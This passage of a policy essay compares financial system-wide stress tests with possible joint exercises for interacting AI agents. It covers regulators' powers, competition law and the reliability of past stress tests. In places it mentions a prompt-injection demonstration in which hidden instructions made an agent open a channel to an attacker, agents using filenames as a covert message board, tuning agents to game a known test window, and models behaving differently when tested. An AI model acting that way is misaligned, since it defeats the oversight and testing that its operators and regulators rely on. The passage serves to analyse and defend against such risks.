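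*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* is closer to the financial side of the SWES. It proposes a "Macroprudential AI Stress Test" in which AI models all receive the same extreme signal and the regulator measures how alike the models are. The scenarios would include second-round effects, and firms with highly correlated models would have to hold more capital. But the proposal is derived from a mathematical model, and the paper says its recommendations depend on that model's assumptions. The proposal also focuses on how AI models would react, whereas some of the most useful discoveries in the SWES were firms' mistaken beliefs about one another.

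*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues for such tests but does not design one. It argues that the tools that protect the financial system focus on human failure rather than failures that emerge when agents interact. It links this gap to the Treasury Committee's call for AI-specific stress tests, which the committee wanted by the end of 2026. The Bank's frontier AI scenario will come after that date and covers a different problem.

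Governments have already run joint tests of AI agents, but the collaboration was among the testers. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise by a network of AI institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission. One part tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with two models acting as agents and two others judging their behaviour. Another part covered cyber security. It was the network's third joint exercise, according to the AI Security Institute, and its main purpose was to improve testing methods. Agents from different companies did not have to compete or adjust to one another.

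A shared exercise could reuse some of that work, particularly on how to judge agents' behaviour consistently, but it would still need somewhere to run the agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, describes the lack of realistic and reproducible test environments as a bottleneck for research on agents that act for different people or organisations. The foundation wants environments where many agents interact over long periods with realistic tools, memory and budgets. Breeden has suggested a more ambitious tool for finance, a "digital twin" of the financial system that could simulate how its participants interact. Either would help with running the agents, but an exercise based on operators' plans could start without them.

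### Agents have no balance sheets

When the Bank of England began the SWES, firms already kept accounts in a common unit, reported to regulators, and knew whom they had borrowed from. AI agents have no balance sheets, and nobody has an agreed map of which agents depend on which services. A sceptic could reasonably object that an organiser would have no figures to combine across agents.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have nothing equivalent to a bank's capital. If an agent leaks a confidential file, no reserve can make it confidential again. They conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, because detection comes too late. This is a strong objection to a test that agents pass or fail.

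But the SWES had no pass mark either. The Bank wanted to know what each firm would need in a crisis, where it would look for it, and what the other firms would provide. Those questions make sense for agents too. The purchasing example needed only four order rates and the name and capacity of each operator's backup, not a balance sheet. Somebody already has each of these pieces of information.

An organiser would first need to collect:

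- a list of the agents that can order, pay, trade or change important systems without a person approving each action
- the model version, cloud provider and other services that each agent needs, and which backups it would try, in order
- each agent's limits on spending and on requests per minute, as its software actually enforces them
- the spare capacity of each shared service, and how it would ration that capacity in a shortage
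- records of what the agents did during past outages.

The order in which operators would use their backups corresponds to the waterfalls in the SWES, which showed that many pension schemes would sell the same kind of bond. Operators have to report this order, because a supplier can list its current customers but not the companies that would turn to it only in an emergency. Suppliers have to report their own capacity. In finance, the survey by the Bank and the FCA is a starting point, since it already asks firms about their AI systems and outside providers.

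Records from past outages are the hardest to combine. One operator's log may show that its agent sent an order, and another's that an agent received one, with no proof that it was the same order. The Gradient Institute recommends a shared system for identifying agents and a tamper-evident log in which each participant signs the record of its own agents' actions. An exercise in a test environment could use such a log from the start, even if the operators don't normally keep one.

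Even a good map would miss some dangers. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes two ways safe components can form an unsafe system. They can interact in ways nobody anticipated, or they can behave unexpectedly along a known link. The four purchasing agents are an example of the second kind, and a map would help to find the shortage. It would not have helped with the OpenAI agents that used filenames as a message board, because nobody would have drawn that link.

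Agents can also acquire new links while they work. The Gradient Institute describes a demonstration in which security researchers used hidden instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection, through which it took messages from an attacker. So in a run with real agents, the organiser should record every connection and report as a finding any that wasn't on the original map.

The data would also go out of date quickly. The Gradient Institute gives the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a few other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents may be competing for the same places, and the old result would be of little use. An organiser could repeat the questions about limits and backups every few months and hold a full exercise only when the answers had changed a lot.

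Better data would still not give the probability of a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers throughout, and say the central open problem is fitting their models to data from real agents and markets. A first exercise could avoid this problem by testing something narrower, such as whether the backup can cope if every operator that has named it switches to it at the same time.

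## Who could run such an exercise, and who would have to take part

To run the purchasing example as a real exercise, an organiser would have to get four operators to name their backup supplier, and the supplier to reveal how many orders it can handle. All five could refuse. In the SWES, the Bank of England got banks to reveal which clients they would not lend more to, which is at least as sensitive. The Bank had legal powers, years of data, strict secrecy rules and responsibility for the whole financial system, and no organisation has all of these for AI agents.

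### What a central bank starts with

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, can order them to hand over information. The largest banks also have to take the Bank's regular stress test, and the Bank can add questions to it. In 2025 it asked about their exposure to private markets, where funds buy companies or lend to them without using a stock exchange or bond market. The banks' answers told the Bank something about the funds without it having to ask them directly. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, put the exposure at £173 billion, or 8% of the banks' wholesale credit limits, in *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* (2026).

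Firms also report their derivatives and repo trades, and the Bank of England combines these reports to estimate how much hedge funds have borrowed. In July 2026 the Bank acknowledged that it still had limited knowledge of who ultimately owns gilts and incomplete data on funds based abroad. But nobody files even partial reports of this kind on what AI agents order, pay or retry.

Firms can trust the Bank with confidential information because the law punishes leaks. Under section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, with a few exceptions, a regulator may not disclose such information without the consent of the firm that supplied it and of anyone else it concerns. A breach is a criminal offence, as the FCA explained when it refused a freedom of information request. The ban applies to whatever a regulator receives in the course of its work, including answers that firms volunteer.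 It doesn't cover anonymised information, so regulators can publish totals.

The Bank's mandate matters too. Its Financial Policy Committee oversees the system as a whole, so it had reason to ask whether 50 sensible plans could all work at once. A supervisor whose only job was to keep each bank safe would have had little reason to ask this.

### The private markets exercise

The second SWES shows that an organiser can recruit firms by asking them to take part. The Bank has much less power over private markets than over banks, yet 17 of the 46 participants are alternative asset managers, such as Apollo, Blackstone and KKR, which run private equity and private credit funds. The others are 11 banks, six traditional asset managers, and 12 pension funds, insurers and other large investors.

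According to the Bank of England, the 17 managers had accounted for around half of private credit to UK companies over the past three years, but only about a third of private equity buyouts. Most of the buyout business is therefore outside the exercise, whereas the first SWES included most of the LDI market.

The Bank does not regulate asset managers, so it could only invite them to take part (Milliken and Seers, 2026, *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock*). Its one relevant power comes from the *Financial Services Act 2010*, which let regulators demand information and documents relevant to financial stability from the managers of certain investment funds. The PRA's *The financial stability information power* (2014) confirms that this power can apply to people the PRA does not authorise. The Bank might be able to use it to make a manager disclose what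 its funds own and owe, but it would be hard to justify using it to make the manager spend months working out what it would do in a hypothetical recession and then reconsider.

| | First SWES | Second SWES |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Gilts, gilt repo, sterling corporate bonds and related derivatives | Private equity and private credit for UK companies, and related loans and bonds |
| Participants | About 50 | 46 |
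| Length of the imagined crisis | Ten working days | Five years |
| Variables in the scenario | About 40 | About 200 |
| Main source of pressure | Margin calls | Defaults, and loans that companies struggle to refinance |
| Final report | November 2024 | Due in the first half of 2027 |

The crisis lasts so much longer because private loans rarely change hands, so their owners are unlikely to sell them off within days. Trouble comes when companies have to replace old loans with new ones. About half of the UK private loans in the exercise fall due by 2030, when the scenario ends.

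The scenario in the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) begins with a geopolitical shock that disrupts supply chains and raises energy prices. UK inflation and the Bank's interest rate both peak at 7%. The economy shrinks by 4%, and unemployment reaches 7.5%. UK shares fall by 35% overall and technology shares by 50%, but energy shares rise by 20%. A shortage of computer hardware slows the development of AI. In the second year, defaults rise, lenders uncover some fraud, and a large life insurer outside the exercise suffers heavy losses. In the third year, many companies need to refinance at once while interest rates are still high.

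The Bank learned a lot before anyone responded to the scenario. The 17 managers supplied data on their investments in over 520 UK companies, and on about 180 private credit funds and 85 private equity funds. The median company's net debt was about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

In return, participants helped to design the scenario. Between the two rounds, the Bank of England plans to give them combined figures on how the others acted. As before, it will publish nothing about individual firms. The Alternative Credit Council, the private credit industry's trade body, also helped with the design and endorsed the exercise in *ACC backs Bank of England's new private markets stress test* (2025). But taking part costs money. *Private credit firms draft in City advisers* (Lyon, 2026) reported that the Bank has let firms bring in outside advisers,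 which suggests that the work is substantial.

A firm that stays away can still read the final report, but it misses the early feedback, a say in the design, and perhaps some goodwill. Goodwill may matter more than it seems, because a House of Lords committee has asked the government to keep the Bank's powers under review, depending on how the exercise turns out. A fund manager that wants to avoid compulsory requests therefore has a reason to help the voluntary exercise succeed. Bailey's reply to the committee covered the benefits and costs for firms but did not address new powers.

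The timetable has slipped a little. The Bank first expected to finish most of its work with firms in 2026 and report in early 2027. By June it was planning to hold the second round in early 2027, and in July it said the final report would come in the first half of that year. The first round was in its final stages in October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Bailey had written that the Bank had to be mindful of firms' constraints, which are harder to ignore when firms can leave. But the first SWES took 17 months, so these exercises are slow anyway.

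### Who could organise one for AI agents

Financial regulators are the obvious choice to run an exercise for agents in finance. They already have power over the banks and insurers that would operate the agents, and they can ask for logs and outsourcing contracts. According to Breeden, the Financial Policy Committee has asked the Bank of England and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and markets. Regulators also have a forum for the exercise in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank co-chairs and where authorities and financial firms prepare for disruption together. The group's AI taskforce has published a baseline for dividing security duties between AI suppliers and financial firms, along with two scenarios of AI-assisted cyber attacks that firms can use in their own tests.

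Financial regulators' power over AI developers is much weaker, but it is growing. Since January 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the services that the supplier provides to financial firms. The Treasury made its first four designations in July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A cloud outage in October 2025 had already affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

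Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the major AI providers designated as well by the end of 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. The Treasury could still add them, because the July designations are part of a rolling programme, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The Bank would then oversee both a developer and the banks that run agents on its models. It would still have no authority over a hospital or a hotel chain whose agents used the same services.

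**AI security institutes** know far more about the agents themselves. The Bank is already working with the UK's AISI to understand what frontier agents could do to financial stability. But AISI is a research body, not a regulator. It tests models because developers let it, and can't make a company reveal its agent's spending limit or backup supplier. It also can't see how operators use a model after release. Its own test agents acted on the live internet in July, so operators would want to know how it planned to contain theirs. AISI could be more useful as a technical partner, running the test environment for an organiser with power over the operators.

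**An industry body** has only the power its members give it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Those members are developers, so the forum can't speak for the companies that deploy agents.

A marketplace or payment network would be in a better position because it can set conditions for joining. Clearing houses already do this when their rules require members to take part in default drills. Visa could require companies to enter their agents in a joint test before using its network, much as the Gradient Institute suggests for online marketplaces. The network's operator would know its capacity and traffic, but not what agents would do elsewhere if it failed. The operator might also be reluctant to publish results that made the network look unreliable.

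Legislators could give **a new regulator** authority over developers and operators in every industry. But it would start with no data, and companies would have no experience of trusting it with secrets. New York has partly avoided these problems by putting its new AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

### What the laws require

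No major AI law in force or about to take effect in December 2026 requires different companies to test their agents together. The closest requirements are in laws about technology failures in finance.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | A joint test across companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties regime | The four designated suppliers | Tests of disruption, and rehearsals of the supplier's incident plan | Required, but only between a supplier and a sample of its customers |
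| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms and their technology suppliers | Regular tests, including staged cyber attacks at major firms | Permitted, and several firms can pool a staged attack on a shared supplier |
| EU AI Act | Mainly developers, and some operators of high-risk systems | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models evaluate their own models | Not required |
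| California's SB 53, in force | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Not required |

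The pooled tests under the EU's resilience act are the closest to what an agent exercise would need. If five banks use the same cloud provider, they can agree with it to run one staged attack instead of five. The act also lets EU financial authorities organise crisis exercises across the sector. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reported that these authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical in November 2025 and can supervise them directly. UK and EU regulators have since agreed to coordinate their oversight of such companies, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). An agent exercise would probably need that cooperation, because many operators' agents would depend on suppliers in both places.

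The EU AI Act gives the European Commission more access to models than any British regulator has. The Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But the act defines systemic risk as arising from the capabilities of very powerful models, so four ordinary purchasing agents that overwhelmed a supplier might not count, however much damage they did. Trading bonds and ordering spare parts are not on the act's list of high-risk uses either. Each EU country must also set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Several operators could probably enter agents in the same sandbox if the authority agreed, though the act does not require them to.

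The three American state laws have a different limit, because they regulate developers. An audit could show whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework, but the auditor would have no reason to ask which backup supplier a hospital's agent uses. Incident reports could help a little, because all large developers send theirs to the same office in California. That office could notice that two companies had reported parts of the same event, but only after it had happened.

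Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. A regulator with staff in several developers could compare confidential information much as the Bank compared firms' answers in the SWES. But without similar access to operators, it would learn about the models and not about the limits, backups and instructions that caused the shortage in the purchasing example.

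None of these laws appears to forbid a joint exercise. A company could hold one next year without waiting for Congress, but it would have to be careful about what it tells its rivals.

### Competition law and trade secrets

Competitors that tell one another their planned prices or purchases can break competition law in Britain, the EU and the US, even if they make no agreement. An agent exercise collects such plans. If four manufacturers learned how much each would pay for parts in a shortage, they could use that to hold down the supplier's price.

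In the SWES, firms told only the regulators their plans. The same arrangement would work for agents, as long as the organiser isn't also a competitor. An industry body run by its members would need an independent administrator whose staff alone could see the members' answers.

The organiser also needs a rule for when a total is safe to share. In 1996, American antitrust authorities issued one for surveys of prices and wages in health care. They would not normally object if an outside party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure, and none accounted for more than 25% of it. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023, so companies can no longer rely on it for protection, but it is still a useful guide. The four purchasing operators would not meet its conditions, because there are only four of them and their plans are about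 the future. The organiser could recruit more operators, or announce that the backup would run short without saying by how much.

In the second round, C and D can each decide separately to halve their orders after hearing about the shortage, but if all four meet and agree on who will cut back, they may have formed a buyers' cartel, even if their purpose was to keep a supplier running. The organiser should therefore collect revised plans separately too, and leave any rationing to the supplier or a regulator.

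Trade secrets are easier to protect. Operators can keep their models and instructions on their own computers, and section 348 protects what they tell a financial regulator. AISI would probably have to rely more on contracts and the general exemptions in freedom of information law, some of which officials have to weigh against the public interest. An operator might accept this weaker protection for a list of backup suppliers, but not for the highest price its agent will pay.

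### Compulsory or voluntary?

Missing participants can do more harm in an exercise on agents than they did in the SWES. With all four operators, the purchasing example had a shortage of 60 orders a minute. If one operator declines, the organiser sees 120 orders and a shortage of 20. If two decline, it sees 80 orders and no shortage. The organiser could double the 80 if it knew the two participants made up half the market, but it would have to guess that the absent operators had chosen the same backup.

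Volunteers may also be unrepresentative. An operator that has never checked its agent's limits has more to fear from an exercise than one that checks them every week, and more to learn. Requiring participation would bring in both kinds of operator and stop any of them from leaving the work to others and reading the report afterwards.

On the other hand, a national law may not reach the companies the exercise needs. Many of the managers in the second SWES have their headquarters outside Britain, but they took part anyway. Volunteers also help to design the scenario, which is valuable when the organiser knows less about the agents than the operators do. Firms that are forced to take part may let their lawyers write the shortest acceptable answer. A voluntary exercise can also start without a new law, while most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would not start until 18 months after Congress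 passed it.

In finance, the Bank compels banks to report what they have lent to private markets, and invites fund managers to explain what they would do in a crisis. The same mix of compulsory and voluntary participation makes sense for agents. There is a good case for making operators report facts such as an agent's enforced limits and its choice of backup, because these are short, easy to check and useless if half of them are missing. Revising a plan after hearing about a shortage is better left voluntary, because it takes judgement and goodwill that a legal order can't compel.

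For a first exercise in British finance, the Bank could probably find enough volunteers among the banks that already use agents. The backup supplier would be harder to persuade, because it may lose customers if it admits how few extra orders it can handle. The exercise can't find a shortage without that figure, so if only one participant were legally required to answer, it should be the supplier.

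## How far the results of stress tests can be trusted

A supplier may want to know whether the results of an exercise can be trusted before it reveals how few extra orders it can handle. Financial supervisors have run stress tests for more than twenty years, and some of the results were badly wrong.

### Five cases and what went wrong

| Case | Result of the test | What happened next | Main fault |
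|---|---|---|---|
| 19 large US banks, 2009 | Ten needed more capital | Nine raised it privately, and confidence returned | None serious |
| Irish banks, July 2010 | Both banks in the test passed | Ireland asked for a rescue in November | Scenario and coverage |
| Dexia, July 2011 | Passed easily | Governments broke it up from October | Coverage, because the test left out cash shortages |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2002 to 2008 | Passed every quarter | Insolvent in September 2008 | Model and scenario |
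| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Not yet tested | Failed in March | Coverage and scenario |

Michael Barr, now a governor of the Federal Reserve, worked at the US Treasury during the 2009 test. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he writes that bank shares recovered after the results came out, and that insuring large banks' debt against default became as cheap as it had been before the worst of the crisis. The test's accuracy was probably not the main reason, since its scenario had US unemployment averaging 8.9% in 2009 and the real figure was 9.3%. The way the authorities used the results mattered more, because investors learned how much capital each bank lacked and knew that the government would provide it if nobody else did.

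In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed seven. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, but four months later Ireland needed a rescue from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, largely because of its banks. The test underestimated losses on property loans, counted losses on government bonds only if banks held them for trading, and left out Anglo Irish Bank, which the state had already nationalised. In March 2011, Ireland's central bank used harsher estimates of loan losses and told four banks to raise €24 billion.

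Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the next European test with capital of 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets, more than twice the pass mark. But it had funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing, which lenders were refusing to renew within three months of the test. The test measured capital, so it could not reveal that Dexia would run out of cash.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgage debt in 2008. Prominent economists had concluded in 2002 that the two companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard in their regulator's new stress test. The companies met it for 24 quarters in a row, then needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

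In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) tried to find out why by rebuilding the part of the model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted. The regulator had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending standards had changed. With quarterly updates and extra data such as credit scores, the model would have shown a shortage of capital a year before the companies failed.

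The scenario had house prices rising for the first two and a half years and falling by 11% overall, but they actually fell by 18%. With both the actual fall in prices and the better model, the test would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the failure. But Frame and colleagues don't count the mild scenario as a flaw in itself, because holding enough capital to survive any imaginable crisis could cost more than it is worth. The test also ignored future business, and the mortgages that did most of the damage dated from 2007 and 2008.

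Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. It had grown so fast that its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. Even an earlier test might have missed the problem. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the main scenario follows past US recessions, in which interest rates usually fell. A fall would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. Britain's LDI crisis of 2022 had already exposed the same weaknesses in which institutions were tested and which scenarios were used.

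### What firms report and what they do

Stress tests depend on what firms report about their present finances and their plans for a crisis. The plans are harder to verify, but even reports about the present can be wrong. After Fannie Mae's regulator forced it to correct its accounts, the new figures showed that it had held less than the legal minimum capital in 2002 and 2003.

One remedy is to compare firms' answers with one another, as the Bank of England did in the SWES. The Federal Reserve instead calculates most losses with its own models, using data from the banks. This keeps the banks' optimism out of the loss estimates, but a mistake in one of those models affects every bank's result.

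An organiser can run AI agents instead of asking operators what they would do, and can run them thousands of times. But repetition only removes errors that differ from run to run. Suppose an agent places orders more slowly in the test environment than at work, because the simulated suppliers take longer to reply. If b is the average gap between its behaviour in the test and at work, s is the typical variation between runs, and n is the number of runs, the typical error is

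√( b² + s² / n )

If an agent's average order rate in the test differs from its real-world average by 8 orders a minute, and its rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10, a single run has a typical error of about 12.8 orders a minute. The error falls to 8.2 after 25 runs and is still 8.0 after 2,500, because more runs average out the variation but leave the gap between the test and the real environment. More runs also don't correct for the fact that some models behave differently when they detect a test.

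### Preparing for the test instead of the crisis

In the late 2010s, some American banks cheaply improved their stress test results by buying what Barr calls "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. These contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

Banks can improve their stress test results by buying hedges that may not protect them in a real recession. Suppose a bank would lose 5 in the test's recession. For a fee of 0.01, it buys a three-month contract that pays 2 if share prices halve, which cuts its loss in the test to about 3. But a real recession may take a year to unfold. The contract would then expire before shares had halved, and a new one would cost 0.5 because investors could see the recession coming, so the bank might have to give up the hedge when it needed it most. Supervisors eventually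 dealt with the practice, but it had already made some results look too good.

Banks can also make their balance sheets look safer on the date the test uses. One remedy is to make that date and the scenario harder to predict. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed choosing the date for its test of trading losses from a full year instead of five months. Under the final rules, banks with large trading businesses face two different market shocks each year, and the larger loss counts, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

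Operators could do the same with their agents. If they know that an exercise always simulates a ten-minute failure, they can tell their agents to place no orders for the first ten minutes of any outage. The agents would do very well in the exercise, but in a real hour-long outage they would all start ordering from the backup in the eleventh minute. An operator could search for such tricks automatically by trying thousands of instructions on a copy of the exercise.

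The organiser can make cheating harder by drawing the length of the failure at random and keeping it secret. The incentive to cheat depends on how the results will be used. An operator gains little by gaming an exercise that nobody can fail, but would gain a lot if a marketplace admitted only agents with good results.

### Whether regulators should publish their models

Banks can prepare for a test much more precisely if they know the regulator's equations. In December 2024, American bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should put its models and scenarios out for public comment. The following year the Federal Reserve proposed doing so and published its models' equations, variables and coefficients. It finalised the changes on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1, with Barr voting against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

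The case for publishing stress-test models is strong in principle. Academics and analysts can find mistakes in them, banks can plan their capital better, investors can judge the banks' risks better, and the public can check whether the regulator is treating banks fairly.

One objection in Barr (2025), *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, is that banks will rely on the Federal Reserve's models instead of developing their own. Barr warns of a "model monoculture" and of banks crowding into assets whose risks the published models underestimate.

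Suppose a bank has 100 in ordinary loans, and the published model correctly predicts that it would lose 6 on them in a crisis. For a newer kind of loan, the model predicts a loss of 4 per 100, but the real loss would be 8. If the bank moves half of its money into the newer loans, its predicted loss drops from 6 to 5 while its real loss rises from 6 to 7. When every bank can see that the newer loans lower its predicted loss, many of them may end up with the same loans, and in a crisis they may all try to sell them at once.

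Barr also expects banks to complain only about models that are too harsh. He calculated that the Federal Reserve's new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised banks' projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms as a whole to leave capital requirements roughly unchanged, partly because a new model of banks' income offsets much of that increase. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the income model relies on the banks' own estimates.

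The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac offers some evidence both for and against publishing a test's model. The law required the companies' regulator to publish its whole model, so any change meant a lengthy public process. Frame and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason the regulator never updated the model. But these researchers could rebuild the model and find its faults only because the regulator had published it. Outsiders might have found the same faults in 2006 if the companies had also released data on individual loans.

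Barr would avoid the dilemma by no longer using the test to set capital requirements. Banks would then have less reason to game it, and the regulator could change its models freely. He would raise other requirements to compensate. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, replied that this would abandon the move towards transparency, according to Banking Dive. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who takes Barr's side, said of the plan to make requirements steadier that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." An exercise for AI agents could start the way Barr wants, because no capital requirement or licence depends on it yet.

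Publishing a stress test's findings could make agents more alike. Suppose a report recommends that agents wait 30 seconds before resending a failed order, and every operator follows the advice. If 600 orders fail at once, the backup supplier receives all 600 in the same second, half a minute later. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to a minute, the supplier receives about 10 a second. The organiser could publish its methods and old scenarios but keep the next scenario secret until the day of the test.

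### How quickly results go out of date

Public comment also takes time. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) left banks' test-based capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could consider comments on its models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this froze the requirements at "outdated levels". The 2025 proposal would also move the date of the balance sheets used in the test from the end of December to the end of September, so results published in June would describe banks as they were nine months earlier instead of six.

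From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's last two results, and it expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. A short calculation shows where a reduction of that size can come from. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a bank's results in three successive years, the requirement used to change by x₃ − x₂ in the third year. With averaging, it changes by

(x₃ + x₂) / 2 − (x₂ + x₁) / 2 = (x₃ − x₁) / 2

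If the results move randomly around a steady level, x₃ is typically as far from x₁ as from x₂, so averaging typically halves the change. This is useful when the swings are noise. But if a bank really has become riskier, and its projected loss has risen from 2% to 4% of its assets, its requirement reflects a loss of only 3% in the first year and the full 4% a year later.

Results for AI agents would go out of date much faster, because models and instructions can change within weeks. Suppose that in any given week there is a 5% chance that an operator makes a change large enough to alter its agent's behaviour in a shortage. After 12 weeks, the chance that one particular operator has made no such change is

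0.95¹² = 54%

If each of four operators independently has a 5% chance of changing its agent in any given period, the chance that none has done so after 12 periods is 0.95⁴⁸, or about 9%. A shared exercise therefore goes out of date sooner than a test of one agent, because a change by any participant can invalidate the result.

Exercises for agents also have the advantage that an organiser can save an agent's instructions and settings and run the old and new versions side by side, whereas a bank's staff and balance sheet can't be restored to an earlier date. If a shortage appears only with the new version of one agent, the organiser can start by examining what changed in that agent. This works only while the developer keeps the old model available, so the organiser would have to arrange that in advance.

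### What a pass is worth

Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that large American banks' total capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any test since the Federal Reserve reformed the system in 2020. All of them passed and went on to pay shareholders record sums, 鲍 reported. The smaller fall in capital may mean that the banks have become safer, but it could also come from an easier test. Barr had complained in February that changes to the models made the test less severe.

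Passing a stress test is some evidence that a bank is safe, but weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 banks are fragile, and a test passes 20 of them along with 900 of the 950 sound banks. A pass then lowers the chance that a bank is fragile from 5% to about 2% (20 of 920). This improvement can disappear if banks respond by taking more risk. Barr argues that if banks can predict their results, they will do this by holding less capital above the minimum.

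The American test also leaves out the contagion that would occur if several large banks got into trouble at once. Barr says the Federal Reserve should make cautious assumptions elsewhere in the test to allow for this. Replacing those assumptions with more accurate estimates for each bank may therefore make the test less accurate for the system as a whole.

Regulators can reduce false reassurance by testing against several different crises. When Barr led supervision at the Federal Reserve, it added scenarios that did not affect capital requirements, including one with high inflation in a weak economy and another in which large non-banks failed. Testing a range of scenarios is more likely to reveal banks' vulnerability to rising interest rates than a test that always follows a typical recession.

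An exercise for AI agents could mislead people even without a pass mark. Suppose four operators each send 25 orders a minute to a backup supplier that can handle 100, and the exercise finds no shortage. Reassured, each operator raises its agent's limit by 10%. The total rises to 110 orders a minute, which overloads the backup. Reporting that the backup had no spare capacity left would have been more useful than reporting that no shortage was found.

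### Checking predictions against real disruptions

The best evidence that a shared exercise can be trusted would be that it correctly predicted what happened in a later outage. Real outages never quite match the scenario, so the organiser needs to tell whether an error came from the scenario or from the prediction of how agents react. Frame and colleagues separated these two kinds of error for mortgages by running the regulator's test with the actual fall in house prices.

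Suppose the exercise with four purchasing agents predicted that 60 orders a minute would go unserved if the main supplier failed. The supplier later fails, and 90 go unserved, even though the backup can handle 110 orders a minute that day instead of the 100 assumed in the scenario. With the correct capacity, the exercise would have predicted a shortage of 50, so its prediction of demand was too low by 40. The organiser can then look for the source of the extra 40 orders, which may have come from agents resending failed orders, or from a fifth company that used the same backup but did not take part in the exercise.

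The organiser should write down its predictions beforehand, with dates and numbers, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. It should also compare them with predictions from a simpler method, such as adding up the orders that each operator reports for its own agent. If addition predicts shortages equally well, the organiser does not need to run the agents together.

One correct prediction proves little. Suppose an exercise marks some services as likely to run short and others as safe, and real failures later test five of each kind. Four of the five marked services run short, as does one of the five others. If the marks had no predictive value, a result at least this good would still occur by chance about 10% of the time. With ten services of each kind and the same proportions, that probability falls to about 1%.

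Financial regulators rarely get to check the results of a stress test against real events. The market turmoil of 2026 was only a partial check on the SWES, because firms' positions had changed by then. Computer services fail far more often than financial systems do, so within a few years an exercise for agents could build up a record of how its results compare with real failures.

Suppliers could also create small disruptions on purpose. Netflix has long switched off some of its own servers at random to check that its service keeps running. A supplier could close for one minute at a quiet hour, with the operators' consent, and compare the agents' orders with the prediction. This would test the agents and instructions that operators actually use. But a one-minute closure might not exhaust the backup's capacity, so a good result would not show how the agents behave in a severe shortage.

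A successful exercise can also make its own predictions less likely to come true, because participants may change their plans in response. If two of the four operators choose a different backup after seeing the results, the predicted shortage will not occur in the next outage. To estimate what would have happened without the exercise, the organiser would need to record what each operator changed and rerun the outage with the old settings.
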